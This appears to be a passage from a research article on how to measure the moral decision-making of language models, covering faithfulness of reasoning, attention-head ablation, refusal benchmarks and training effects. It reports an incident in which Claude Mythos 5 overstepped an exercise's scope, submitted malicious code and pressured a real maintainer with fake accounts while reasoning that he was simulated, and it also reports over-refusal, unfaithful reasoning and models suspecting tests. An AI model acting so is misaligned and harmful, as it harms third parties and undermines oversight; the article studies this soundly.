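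Models often fail the second condition. In a common test, researchers add a hint to the prompt and check whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning models mention the hints they use less than 20 percent of the time, though they are more faithful than other models. In a moral dilemma, a model could similarly answer "no" out of habit while its written reasoning discusses a duty not to kill.

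A model's written reasoning can still affect its answers. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models, and compared 30,000 runs with hints to 15,000 without. The hints influenced the answers, but the models did not acknowledge this.

Deleting part of the reasoning gives a result that is harder to interpret, because the answer may change only because the reasoning breaks off. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studied when a model should intervene in a non-moral task, therefore replaced the second half of the reasoning with neutral text of the same length and found that the content had a "measurable but modest" influence.

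*Lie to Me* (2026) points out that the faithfulness of a model's written reasoning also depends on the model and the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, but that models often keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. This is a particular concern for simple dilemmas. A model probably doesn't need several paragraphs to work out that five deaths are more than one, so its reasoning may have little effect on the answer. With many closed models, researchers also see only a summary of the reasoning.

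*Position* (2026), a paper on making models more self-consistent, describes a more direct check, which is to change the factor that the reasoning presents as decisive. Suppose a model refuses to give the fatal medication when the virus causes only stomach cramps, and writes that killing a patient is always wrong. If it gives the medication when the virus is deadly, a rule without exceptions did not decide its first answer. If it refuses again, the result fits the stated rule, but it also fits a preference for inaction. The researcher could then replace the sentence about killing with neutral text and see whether the refusal disappears.

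Researchers can also give a model the rule, as *CORDA* did with its order of moral priorities. Some models already made the choice that fit this order without being instructed to, and others switched to it when instructed. A switch shows that a stated rule can control a model's choice, but not that the model applies the rule when nobody states it.

### Thinking about reasons before answering

Psychologists can test whether reasons influence people's answers without relying on the reasons people report. Ng and colleagues did this by randomly assigning people to think about reasons or not. Across their three experiments, with 917 people, N was 0.61 among those who thought about reasons and 0.56 among the others. C was 0.26 and I was 0.54 in both groups. Only in the second experiment was C higher among those who thought about reasons, at 0.32 compared with 0.29.

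The third experiment tested whether any kind of thinking would have the same effect. N was 0.67 for people who thought about reasons, 0.59 for those who thought about their gut reactions, and 0.61 for those who simply followed their gut reactions. The groups took about the same time, so what people thought about seems to have mattered more than how long they thought.

This is good evidence that reasons can influence answers as well as justify them afterwards, but it doesn't show that people were applying rules. Ng and colleagues did not record what participants thought, and they say that participants need not have thought more about norms. People who expected to explain themselves may have chosen the answers that were easiest to defend. Excluding five stories whose norm manipulation is questionable also made the effect much smaller, though it was still present.

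Nobody appears to have tested a language model's reasoning in the same way, using all four types of dilemma. The closest study, by Madur, compared each model's answers with reasoning switched on and off. The majority verdict changed in 1 percent of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6 percent for GPT-5.5, 8 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9 percent for Qwen3.5. The ethical theory stated as the basis for the answer changed more often, in 9 to 19 percent of scenarios.

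Madur concludes that reasoning changes the label more often than the verdict. But the label also varied more when Madur repeated the same prompt three times in the same mode. The verdict varied in up to 7 scenarios and the label in 4 to 22, so much of the change between modes could be ordinary variation between runs.

The comparison also doesn't fully separate reasoning from no reasoning. The models were prompted for a verdict and a short justification in both modes, and Gemini still did some reasoning at its lowest setting. With reasoning on, Claude averaged only 33 reasoning tokens, compared with 2,639 for Qwen3.5, so Claude's stable verdicts are little evidence of what longer reasoning would do.

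Samway and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning might affect models differently from people. They compared six reasoning models with similar ordinary models that were told to reason step by step. On average, the reasoning models gave more consequentialist reasons and saved the larger group more often. Qwen 3 32B, for example, scored 0.95 on the scale for saving the larger group with its reasoning mode off and 1.00 with it on. Both versions reasoned before answering, however, so the comparison is between two kinds of reasoning.

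Neither study varied norms and consequences separately, so neither can show whether reasoning changes N, C or both. Counting changed verdicts on standard dilemmas could miss an effect, as it would have in Ng and colleagues' experiments.

### Altering components inside a model

When developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, researchers can intervene in its computations. They often study attention heads, components that bring information from earlier words into the processing of the current one. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two slightly different prompts, copy one head's output from the first run into the second, and measure how much the answer changes. In ablation, they replace a head's output with its average value, which removes the information the head contributed about that prompt.

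Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, used both techniques on 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of phrases, one better than the other, and kept 227 pairs after five people checked them. Some pairs were moral, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others involved other kinds of norms, such as greeting or avoiding the host at a party, and the rest described things, such as a good or bad harvest. The models completed sentences such as "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally", and the researchers compared the probabilities of positive and negative words.

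Using an earlier set of phrases, Liga and colleagues had found ten heads in each model that seemed especially important for moral answers. In the new pairs, these heads were no more important for moral judgments than for judgments by other norms. Their share of the total effect of all heads on moral pairs, divided by their share on other normative pairs, was 1.00 (97.5 percent interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word "morally", this ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96).

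Removing the ten heads reduced the models' preference for the better phrase by a median of 23 percent on moral pairs and 28 percent on other normative pairs. Removing ten random heads reduced it by about 1 percent. Descriptive judgments also relied on the ten heads, though somewhat less when the phrases were about things. Without the word "morally", judgments about good or bad luck, such as winning or losing a raffle, relied on them as much as judgments about conduct. The heads therefore seem to be part of a shared pathway for judging whether something is good or bad.

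The models did distinguish moral matters from others. When asked what kind of matter a phrase was, they gave the highest probability to the right standard 81 to 92 percent of the time. Removing the internal signal associated with moral words weakened moral judgments by 2 to 11 percent in seven of the eight models tested. Something specific to morality therefore contributes slightly to the answers.

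Two of the findings are reasons for caution when looking for a rule inside a model. A simple classifier could identify the kind of norm from the output of the ten heads with 83 percent accuracy, but it did equally well with ten random heads. A component can therefore contain information without having a special role in the judgment. Liga and colleagues also examined patterns of activity that had seemed to represent moral content. Most responded mainly to the word "morally", and were active even when the word followed a phrase about a harvest.

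The study doesn't show whether models process rules and outcomes separately. Mocking a crying child breaks a norm and also makes the child feel worse, so the pair resembles a congruent case. Etiquette also has rules. The shared pathway could carry information about norms, consequences or both.

It may also matter less for dilemmas, which ask for a choice. When the models chose between two phrases labelled A and B, only six or seven of the 14 were affected more by removing the ten heads than by removing any of the random sets.

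### What would reveal a separate rule process?

Researchers would have to use these techniques on dilemmas that vary norms and consequences separately. The table starts with the earlier example of a model with a C of 0.2, an N of 0.5 and an I of 0.6. It shows what might happen if researchers removed a component that carries only the influence of norms, or one that carries the influence of both norms and consequences. In each case, the removal halves that influence on how often the model acts.

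| | Forbidden, beneficial | Forbidden, costly | Required, beneficial | Required, costly | C | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 36% | 16% | 76% | 56% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Norm component removed | 44% | 24% | 64% | 44% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Shared component removed | 38% | 28% | 58% | 48% | 0.10 | 0.22 |

N falls by about half in both cases, so a lower N is not enough to identify a separate process. The influence of consequences must also stay the same. Even that could happen if the influence of norms were easier to disrupt. The evidence would be much stronger if removing a different component weakened the influence of consequences and left the influence of norms intact.

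As a further test, researchers can use patching to copy a norm component's output from a dilemma where the norm forbids the action into one where the norm requires it, which should make the model less likely to act. Patching between versions of a dilemma that differ only in their consequences should have no effect.

The researchers would also need to choose the components using some stories and test them on others, since Liga and colleagues found that components look more specialised on the examples used to select them. Reversing a norm usually changes the wording too, so a component that only responds to the word "kill" could be mistaken for one that carries a rule against killing. A component that carries a rule should have the same effect when only the wording changes. If the component also affected dilemmas about promises and honesty, an aversion to violence would be unlikely to explain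 its effect.

Failing to find a separate component for rules wouldn't show that a model has none, because it could use the same attention heads to apply a rule against killing and to count lives.

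## Can the method be applied to what models refuse and do?

The dilemmas ask a model to judge an action in a story. Users more often ask a model for help, and developers also let models act on their own, for example by running code. Like a verdict, a refusal or an action can come from a rule, from concern about harm, or from a general readiness to decline. But scores from stories may not describe refusals and actions, and researchers first have to distinguish several kinds of response.

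### Verdicts, non-answers and refusals to help

Suppose the hospital director in the virus dilemma asks a language model whether to give the fatal medication. The model may give a verdict by replying that this would be wrong, or a non-answer by replying that it can't make such decisions. If the director then asks the model to write the order to the pharmacy, it may refuse to help.

A model can give one of these responses without the others. It might say that giving the medication is wrong and still write the order, because the decision belongs to the director. Or it might approve of giving the medication but refuse to write the order, because its developers trained it to be careful with medical instructions. Only the verdict bears directly on C, N and I. A non-answer is weak evidence of the verdict, as Himmelreich's results for o3-mini showed.

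Refusals also complicate tests of what models do. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four frontier models sabotage safety research when they work as coding assistants in an AI lab. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to take part in the research. A model can't sabotage a task it declines, so these refusals provide no evidence about how the models would have done the work.

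### How the coding of non-answers changes the scores

Imagine that a language model answers 100 questions of each CNI type and often gives no answer when the action would kill someone.

| | Forbidden, beneficial | Forbidden, costly | Required, beneficial | Required, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 36 | 24 | 72 | 60 |
| Don't act | 24 | 36 | 18 | 40 |
| No answer | 40 | 40 | 10 | 0 |

One researcher counts the non-answers as inaction, and another drops them.

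| Coding | Forbidden, beneficial | Forbidden, costly | Required, beneficial | Required, costly | C | N | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as inaction | 36% | 24% | 72% | 60% | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Dropped | 60% | 40% | 80% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The first researcher would report that the model is fairly sensitive to norms and slightly prefers inaction, while the second would report that it is less sensitive to norms and clearly prefers action. The CNI equations fit both rows perfectly, so the fit can't show which coding is right.

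Counting non-answers as inaction treats them as judgments that the director should do nothing. Dropping them gives accurate rates only if the model would have answered those questions in the same proportions as the rest. If every non-answer instead replaced an approval of a killing, the true rates of acting in the forbidden cases would be 76 and 64 percent, higher than under either coding. The CNIS model doesn't solve this problem. It assumes that people skip a dilemma only when consequences and norms have left it unsettled, but a language model's trained refusal may occur before it has weighed either.

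### A four-condition design for requests

The four-condition design has a close analogue for requests, in which helping takes the place of acting. The researcher varies whether the request resembles one that the model should refuse, rather than reversing a norm, and whether helping would do more harm than good, rather than changing the costs and benefits in a story.

| | Helping is harmless | Helping is harmful |
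|---|---|---|
| Resembles a prohibited request | Asking how to "kill" a computer process | An openly harmful request |
| Resembles an ordinary request | An everyday question | A harmful request in innocuous wording |

Appearance and harm favour different responses in the top left and bottom right cells, so these are the incongruent cases. The C score would measure how much harm changes the model's willingness to help, and the N score would measure how much appearance changes it. The I score would measure the model's readiness to decline regardless of either.

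Many safety tests cover only part of this table. XSTest, for instance, measures over-refusal with harmless requests that contain sensitive words. A model that helped with everything would get a perfect score on such a test, just as a respondent who always acts would look like a utilitarian on the standard dilemmas.

The analogy is imperfect because a harmless request can resemble a forbidden one without breaking any rule. No sensible rule forbids asking how to stop a computer program, so a high N on these requests could mean that the model applies its developer's policy, or only that it reacts to the word "kill". To tell these apart, a researcher could compare harmless requests that the written policy covers with harmless requests that only share its vocabulary. The consequences of a request are also less certain than those in a dilemma. In a dilemma, the virus is deadly by stipulation, but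 a model has to infer the harm of a request, partly from what users say about their purpose.

### What a benchmark of mismatched requests shows

In *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) introduce CB-Bench, a set of 600 requests built on nearly this plan. Each of its 150 groups contains a harmful question and a harmless one on the same topic. Each question appears twice, once after a sentence that gives the user a legitimate purpose and once after a sentence that suggests a sinister one. Wu and colleagues tested 12 open models and concluded that all of them show "consequence-blindness", meaning that they rely on how a request sounds and neglect what would follow from answering it.

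The table gives the results for six of the models.

| Model | Refused harmless question with sinister background | Answered harmful question with legitimate background |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% | 22% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18% | 69% |
| Qwen3-30B, ordinary version | 38% | 20% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 57% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 9% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 46% | 17% |

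These percentages can't go straight into the CNI or CAN formulas, because they are conditional. The first column covers only groups in which the model answered the harmless question when the background was legitimate. The second covers only groups in which it refused the harmful question when the background was sinister.

For some models, however, the published figures are enough to work out roughly what happened in all four cells. If a model responded to each request once, every percentage must be a fraction with a denominator of at most 150, and all 24 published rates match such a fraction. For Llama-3.1-8B and the ordinary version of Qwen3-30B, each rate matches only one. Llama's 21.99 percent, for example, must be 31 out of 141, so the model refused the openly harmful question in 141 of the 150 groups and answered it in the other nine. The results remain uncertain only for a few groups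 that the conditional rates leave out.

| How often the model helped | Looks prohibited, harmless | Looks prohibited, harmful | Looks ordinary, harmless | Looks ordinary, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55–59% | 6% | 95% | 21–27% |
| Qwen3-30B, ordinary version | 59–63% | 5% | 96% | 19–24% |

Liu and Liao's CAN formulas give Llama a C of about 0.6 and an N of about 0.3, and Qwen has nearly the same scores. Harm changed these models' willingness to help about twice as much as appearance did, so "blindness" is the wrong word for them, though they make many mistakes in the mismatched cells. The CNI model would not fit Llama's answers well, because harm shifted Llama's rate of helping by about 50 percentage points when the request looked prohibited and about 70 when it looked ordinary.

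The same method fails for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B because its 84 percent could be either 31 out of 37 groups or 124 out of 148. If it is 31 out of 37, the model answered three quarters of even the openly harmful questions, so harm had little effect on whether it answered. If it is 124 out of 148, the model refused almost all of the openly harmful questions but answered most of the same questions when the background was legitimate, so appearance had a large effect. Researchers should publish all four rates so that readers can tell which case applies.

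The high C for the other two models also needs a caveat, because a model could get one without estimating any harm. In CB-Bench, the harmful question asks how to do something dangerous, while the harmless one typically asks about laws, ethics or consequences. A model that had learned to answer legal questions and decline requests for dangerous procedures would therefore get a high C. Part of the effect of appearance may also be good judgement, since someone who announces a sinister purpose has given a real reason to expect harm.

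Scoring the answers also adds noise. When three people rated 100 answers for harmfulness on a five-point scale, their ratings were all within one point of each other for only 61 percent of the answers. For 84 percent, they agreed on whether the model had refused.

Wu and colleagues also report that reasoning models do worse, mainly because they refuse more harmless requests. This is true of Qwen3-30B, but not of the DeepSeek models built on Llama and Qwen. The Llama-based model refused 9 percent of harmless requests, compared with 43 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, and answered 84 percent of harmful ones, compared with 22 percent. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen-based model differed from its ordinary counterpart in the same direction, but by less. A general readiness to help, the opposite of a high I, would explain this pattern better than a change in how the models weigh appearance against harm.

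### How training may shape the scores

In 2025, OpenAI researchers described a move from "hard refusals" to "safe-completions". The older training teaches a model to decide whether to comply or refuse based on the request. The newer training is based on the safety of the answer instead, so a model can give general information and leave out the dangerous details. If this works as intended, the model's response should depend less on how a request looks and more on the harm an answer could cause.

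Partial answers also make a yes/no coding unreliable. Suppose a model fully answers 90 percent of harmless requests, gives a safe partial answer to 60 percent of harmful ones, and refuses the other 40 percent. Harm lowers the rate of helping by 30 percentage points if the researcher counts partial answers as help, but by 90 if they count as refusals. The researcher would have to score how much dangerous content each answer contains. The CAN formulas would suit such data better than the CNI model because they accept ratings.

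Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases and elsewhere explains the reasons for the desired behaviour. A model that followed such a document perfectly might ignore consequences under the firm rules and weigh them carefully everywhere else. If the firm rules covered a quarter of the test cases and the model always chose the better outcome in the rest, the pooled scores would be a C of 0.75 and an N of 1. A researcher would have to score the cases under firm rules separately to see that the model has two policies.

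Such documents describe what a developer wants, but training may produce something else. In a small example, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 4,000 answers, each preceded by reasoning about consequences, and compared it with versions trained on general safety reasoning or on safe answers without reasoning.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Refused harmless question with sinister background | Answered harmful question with legitimate background |
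|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 26% | 61% |
| Safe answers without reasoning | 69% | 15% |
| General safety reasoning | 55% | 20% |
| Reasoning about consequences | 53% | 17% |

Greater sensitivity to harm should make a model answer fewer harmful questions and more harmless ones. All three kinds of training instead made it refuse more of both, which looks more like a rise in I. Reasoning of either kind lessened this problem, but reasoning about consequences was only two or three points better than general safety reasoning, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 150 groups. On XSTest, Qwen answered 71 percent of the harmless requests after training on consequences, up from 66 percent, but a Mistral model trained the same way answered slightly fewer than before.

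Wu and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to recognise harmful requests from Qwen2.5-7B's internal activity. They trained it only on cases in which appearance and harm agreed, then tested it on cases in which they didn't. In the middle layers, it was almost always right. They conclude that the model represents the difference between appearance and harm but doesn't consistently use it in its decisions. But the classifier may have learned to distinguish procedural questions from legal ones, which would be enough to succeed on this benchmark.

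### Do verdicts predict conduct?

In the coin-toss studies, people with a higher N showed fewer signs of cheating. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on language models, which would measure a model's CNI scores on one set of stories and give it an opportunity to cheat in a separate task.

Some research compares what models call right with what they say they would do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mini, a story about someone who witnesses a crime. The crimes ranged from minor to critical (for assault, from a shove to a beating that puts someone in hospital), and the offenders ranged from strangers to members of the witness's family. Each model answered 1,296 prompts three times. A third of the prompts asked "Is it right to report it in that situation?", a third asked whether people report it, and a third asked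 "Do you report it in that situation?"

On average, the models answered yes to more than 90 percent of questions about what was right and about what they would do, but to only about half of questions about what people do. The share of yes answers about people fell sharply when the offender was a friend or relative. The researchers conclude that the models' decisions follow their moral judgements rather than their expectations of human behaviour.

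This is weak evidence about conduct, because the models only answered the question "Do you report?" and never had the chance to report anyone. Two averages above 90 percent must also be within 10 points of each other, whatever produces them. Reporting is always an action, and "yes" always means reporting, so the study can't separate a norm of reporting from a preference for action. The human comparison is also limited. Four annotators judged whether each of 80 cases *should* be reported, and the researchers used their answers to check the models' predictions of what people *would* do, although people's answers to these two questions can differ.

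### A replay of a real attack

A security incident provided a much more direct comparison. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The exercise was deliberately connected to the real internet, and the model's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but no harm resulted.

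During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this belief explained the attack. In long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's earlier work with a summary. They took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 statements suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Then they either let the model continue in a simulated environment or asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

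After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person, but it still attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 runs.

These results cannot be converted directly into C and N scores. Information about harm did not change the attack rate, and an explicit ban lowered it by 88 percentage points, which resembles a C of zero and a high N. But the 16 statements about harm also implied that the maintainer was outside the permitted scope, so they concerned a norm as well as consequences. The ban appeared only together with all 16 statements, so its effect alone is unknown. And when a model attacks in every run, a moderate fall in its inclination to attack may not show in the attack rate. To estimate the two influences,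 researchers would have to vary the harm and the permission separately, in a task that the model sometimes declines.

Inertia is another possible explanation. The replay began when Mythos 5 was about to submit the code, so continuing meant following a plan that was already under way. As the task went on, the model also became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated, although it had found no good evidence for this. Replaying the task from before the model had formed the plan would help to distinguish inertia from indifference to harm.

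There is better evidence that models' words and actions differ than there is about why. All of the seven models in this comparison except Claude Opus 5.5 frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that an attack would harm real people. However, the size of the gap depends partly on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap only in Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

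The models may not have weighed the harm while working. Depending on the model, their written reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57 percent of the runs in which they attacked. When researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad arguments that the maintainer was not. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid arguments supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this pattern "motivated reasoning". They suspect the cause is training that favours completing tasks, but acknowledge that their evidence is indirect.

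A model may therefore have a high C in process dissociation stories, where the prompt states the consequences and the only question is about them, and still disregard consequences in a long task. Researchers can't assume that the model considers the same facts in both.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises with a permitted target. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it stopped before doing so, the main justification in its reasoning.

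| Model | Attempted delivery | Main stated reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
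| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 have the same attack rate, but their stated reasons suggest that only Opus 5.5 held back because of a limit on what it should do. GPT-5.5 might attack if the task were easier. Stated reasons can be unfaithful, so a stronger test would remove the practical obstacles and see which model's attack rate rises.

The results are also harder to interpret because some models suspected they were being tested. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 percent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32 percent may not reflect what it would do with real targets. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as intended, in only 2 percent of runs. The newer Claude models considered this much more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether those models attacked less because their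 training had improved or because they recognised the test.

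## What would a sound study of a language model need?

A sound study would give a language model about a hundred newly written scenarios, each in the four versions of the CNI design, and check separately how the model interprets them. It would vary the wording and the number of lives at stake, and test whether instructions change the scores as they should. Researchers could do all of this with existing tools, and most of the work would be writing good scenarios.

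### New scenarios

A model may have seen published dilemmas in training, along with what people usually say about them. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models. Of these, 66 used fixed sets of cases that later models could have trained on.

The results of *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) fit this worry. About 590 people judged which of two responses to a scenario better identified its morally relevant features. On 12 published scenarios, four of six models did better than non-expert humans. On 12 new scenarios, none did better and three did worse. But the new scenarios also mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant details, so the experiment can't show whether the models had been helped on the published ones by familiarity or by the lack of such details.

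To isolate the effect of familiarity, researchers could write new scenarios in the same tidy style as the published CNI stories and give the model both sets. If C or N differed more between the sets than between random halves of the new set, the model might be recalling the published stories. Researchers should also keep some scenarios unpublished to test later models.

The writers can avoid the faults that Baron and Goodwin found in the original stories. For example, reversing the norm shouldn't introduce a colleague to report. Scenarios about promises and honesty would help show whether a high N extends beyond killing.

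### How the model reads each scenario

For every version, the researcher should also ask the model, in separate requests, which option has the better overall outcome and whether a moral rule forbids or requires the action. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) relied on human ratings, without such a check, to decide which moral principle each scenario violated and how badly. They acknowledge that the models may have read the scenarios differently from the human raters, so the models' choices may not reveal how they rank the principles.

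A study should report two sets of scores, one for all scenarios and one for those that every model reads as intended. If it instead deleted the scenarios each model misread, models would be scored on different sets, and the deleted scenarios might be the ones a model handles worst.

A few very easy cases can show whether a model is doing the task at all. Oh and Demberg asked models whether a self-driving car should kill some pedestrians or spare them. Llama 3.1 70B was right almost every time. Under one wording, Llama 2 7B answered "(B)" 99.89 percent of the time, whichever option that was. These cases should stay out of the scoring, because the CNI model would count mistakes on them as a preference for action or inaction.

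### Grading the stakes

The standard design compares only two levels of benefit. In the table, a forbidden action kills one person and either brings a trivial benefit or saves some number of others. The percentages show how often two imaginary language models take that action.

| | Trivial benefit | Saves 1 | Saves 5 | Saves 50 | Saves 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First language model | 10% | 19% | 40% | 75% | 93% |
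| Second language model | 10% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Comparing the trivial benefit with five lives gives a difference of 30 percentage points for both models. But the second model reacts only to whether any lives are at stake, so it treats five lives the same as five hundred. To measure sensitivity to the number of lives, a researcher can estimate a slope across the last four columns, using a logarithmic scale because the numbers grow so quickly. The first model's log-odds of acting (the logarithm of the chance of acting divided by the chance of not acting) rise by 1.5 for each tenfold increase in lives, while the second model's stay constant.

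When the norm requires saving one person and doing so endangers 1, 5, 50 or 500 others, a model that is sensitive to outcomes should act less often as the number grows. If it acts more often as the number grows in both kinds of case, it may just be reacting to large numbers.

### Wording and irrelevant details

Changes to a case can alter a model's verdict even when they leave the moral facts the same. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. The models chose one of five verdicts for each conflict, such as "self at fault" or "no one at fault".

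| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (three runs of the same prompt didn't all agree) | 8.3% |
| A small edit, such as a different time of day | 7.5% |
| A remark that hints at who is to blame | 10.8% |
| Retelling in a neutral first or third person | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instruction to give a verdict | 55.0% |

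Small edits thus changed verdicts no more often than rerunning the same prompt did, while changes to the point of view and the task format had a much larger effect. Even reasoning models changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts between formats. The rates would probably be lower for a yes/no question about whether the narrator was at fault, because a move between "no one at fault" and "other at fault" would not count as a change. The 55 percent also includes classification errors, because another model sorted the free-form advice into the five verdicts. Two people doing the same classification agreed only 66 percent of the time.

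Answers to dilemmas can be even less stable. When Oh and Demberg tried 16 wordings of each self-driving car dilemma, Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer to all 16 only 12.6 percent of the time. They also found a flaw in an earlier study's scenarios that matters for the I parameter. The same label always marked the option in which the car acted, so a model that habitually chose "Case 1" would seem to have an absolute preference for or against acting.

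Researchers can balance these influences by asking each question in four formats: a yes/no question where "yes" means acting, one where "yes" means not acting, and a choice between labelled options in each of the two orders. With three paraphrases, this makes twelve combinations, which twelve runs of each version can cover. The four versions of a scenario should be worded identically except for the facts under study.

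Unrelated text in the prompt can also change a model's moral choices. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short stories, such as one about a foul smell or a pleasant picnic, before moral scenarios. Unpleasant stories made Llama-3.2-3B over 30 percentage points less likely to choose the rule-following option, even when the right choice was clear. But neutral stories also lowered this model's rate, and in clear cases the average gap between unpleasant and neutral stories was only a little over 10 points even in the most affected model. Much of the 30-point drop therefore seems to come from adding unrelated text of any kind. Three of the four models were small, and the choices of the fourth, GPT-4.1, did not change reliably in the more ambiguous scenarios. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context didn't consistently help,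 and letting them reason reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

An irrelevant detail that appears in all four versions will mainly affect how often the model acts overall. If it appears in only some of them, its effect could be mistaken for an effect of the norm or the consequences.

### Token probabilities or repeated answers?

If a model answers immediately with one word and its developer provides token probabilities, a researcher can read the probability of "yes" directly, which is more precise than estimating it from many runs. But Wasson and colleagues had to leave out Claude because Anthropic doesn't provide these probabilities.

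A model that reasons before answering may reach a different conclusion each time, so the researcher has to run it repeatedly. Researchers can also combine the two methods. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) inserted "Answer:" after the model's reasoning and read the choice at that point, which puts every answer in the same position. This still requires many samples of the reasoning.

Setting the temperature to 0, as Wu and Deng did, is not a good way to reduce noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains that doing so can turn variation between runs into variation between questions, which repeating the questions can't reduce. If a model's true rates of answering "yes" to different questions are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, temperature 0 rounds each rate to 0 or 100 and triples the variance between questions.

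Wasson and colleagues used token probabilities to test a formal model of choice. They asked five language models which of two moral violations was worse. Each violation broke one of seven principles, such as loyalty or care for others' physical well-being. If a model ranks the principles, its choices should be transitive, so a model that judges A worse than B and B worse than C should also judge A worse than C. Each set of choices covered all 21 pairs of principles. Each model produced one set for every combination of six severity levels and two presentation orders, giving 60 sets in total.

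In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's preferences across all 21 pairs fit a single ranking. Only eight sets met a stricter test, which required the model to choose the favoured option at least 90 percent of the time in every pair. Wasson and colleagues conclude that most sets had weak or unstable rankings. Still, 36 is far more than chance would produce, since only about one set in 400 would fit a single ranking if a coin toss decided each preference.

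More troubling, reversing the order of the two violations changed the ranking or the pattern of inconsistencies in 26 of 30 comparisons. Averaging each model's probabilities over all severity levels and both orders hid this instability. Four of the five models then had a consistent ranking, but for three of them it matched none of their individual rankings.

Wasson and colleagues may go too far in calling the average ranking an illusion, because averaging over six violations of each principle reduces the influence of any one example. However, physical harm was more severe than disloyalty at every level, so part of the ranking may reflect severity rather than principle.

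A CNI study should calculate C and N for each scenario and question format before averaging, and report how much they vary. With token probabilities, a researcher could also check within each scenario whether consequences shift the answer equally under both norms.

### How many scenarios?

Twelve scenarios run ten times give 120 answers, but runs of the same scenario tend to agree. The usual correction for this, which Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tests on language models, gives the equivalent number of independent answers:

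effective number = total answers / (1 + (runs per scenario − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between answers to the same scenario.

| ρ | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 22 |
| 0.9 | 13 |
| 1 | 12 |

A sound study needs scenarios with many different plots, because using variants of a few plots can make the results less reliable. Qiu tested a model on 100 maths problems at a time. When all 100 came from different templates, the model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points between samples. With ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. A hundred moral scenarios made by changing the names and places in ten stories could give similarly unreliable results.

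To find how many scenarios would detect a difference of 0.1 in C between two language models, we can use Miller's formula. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, it is:

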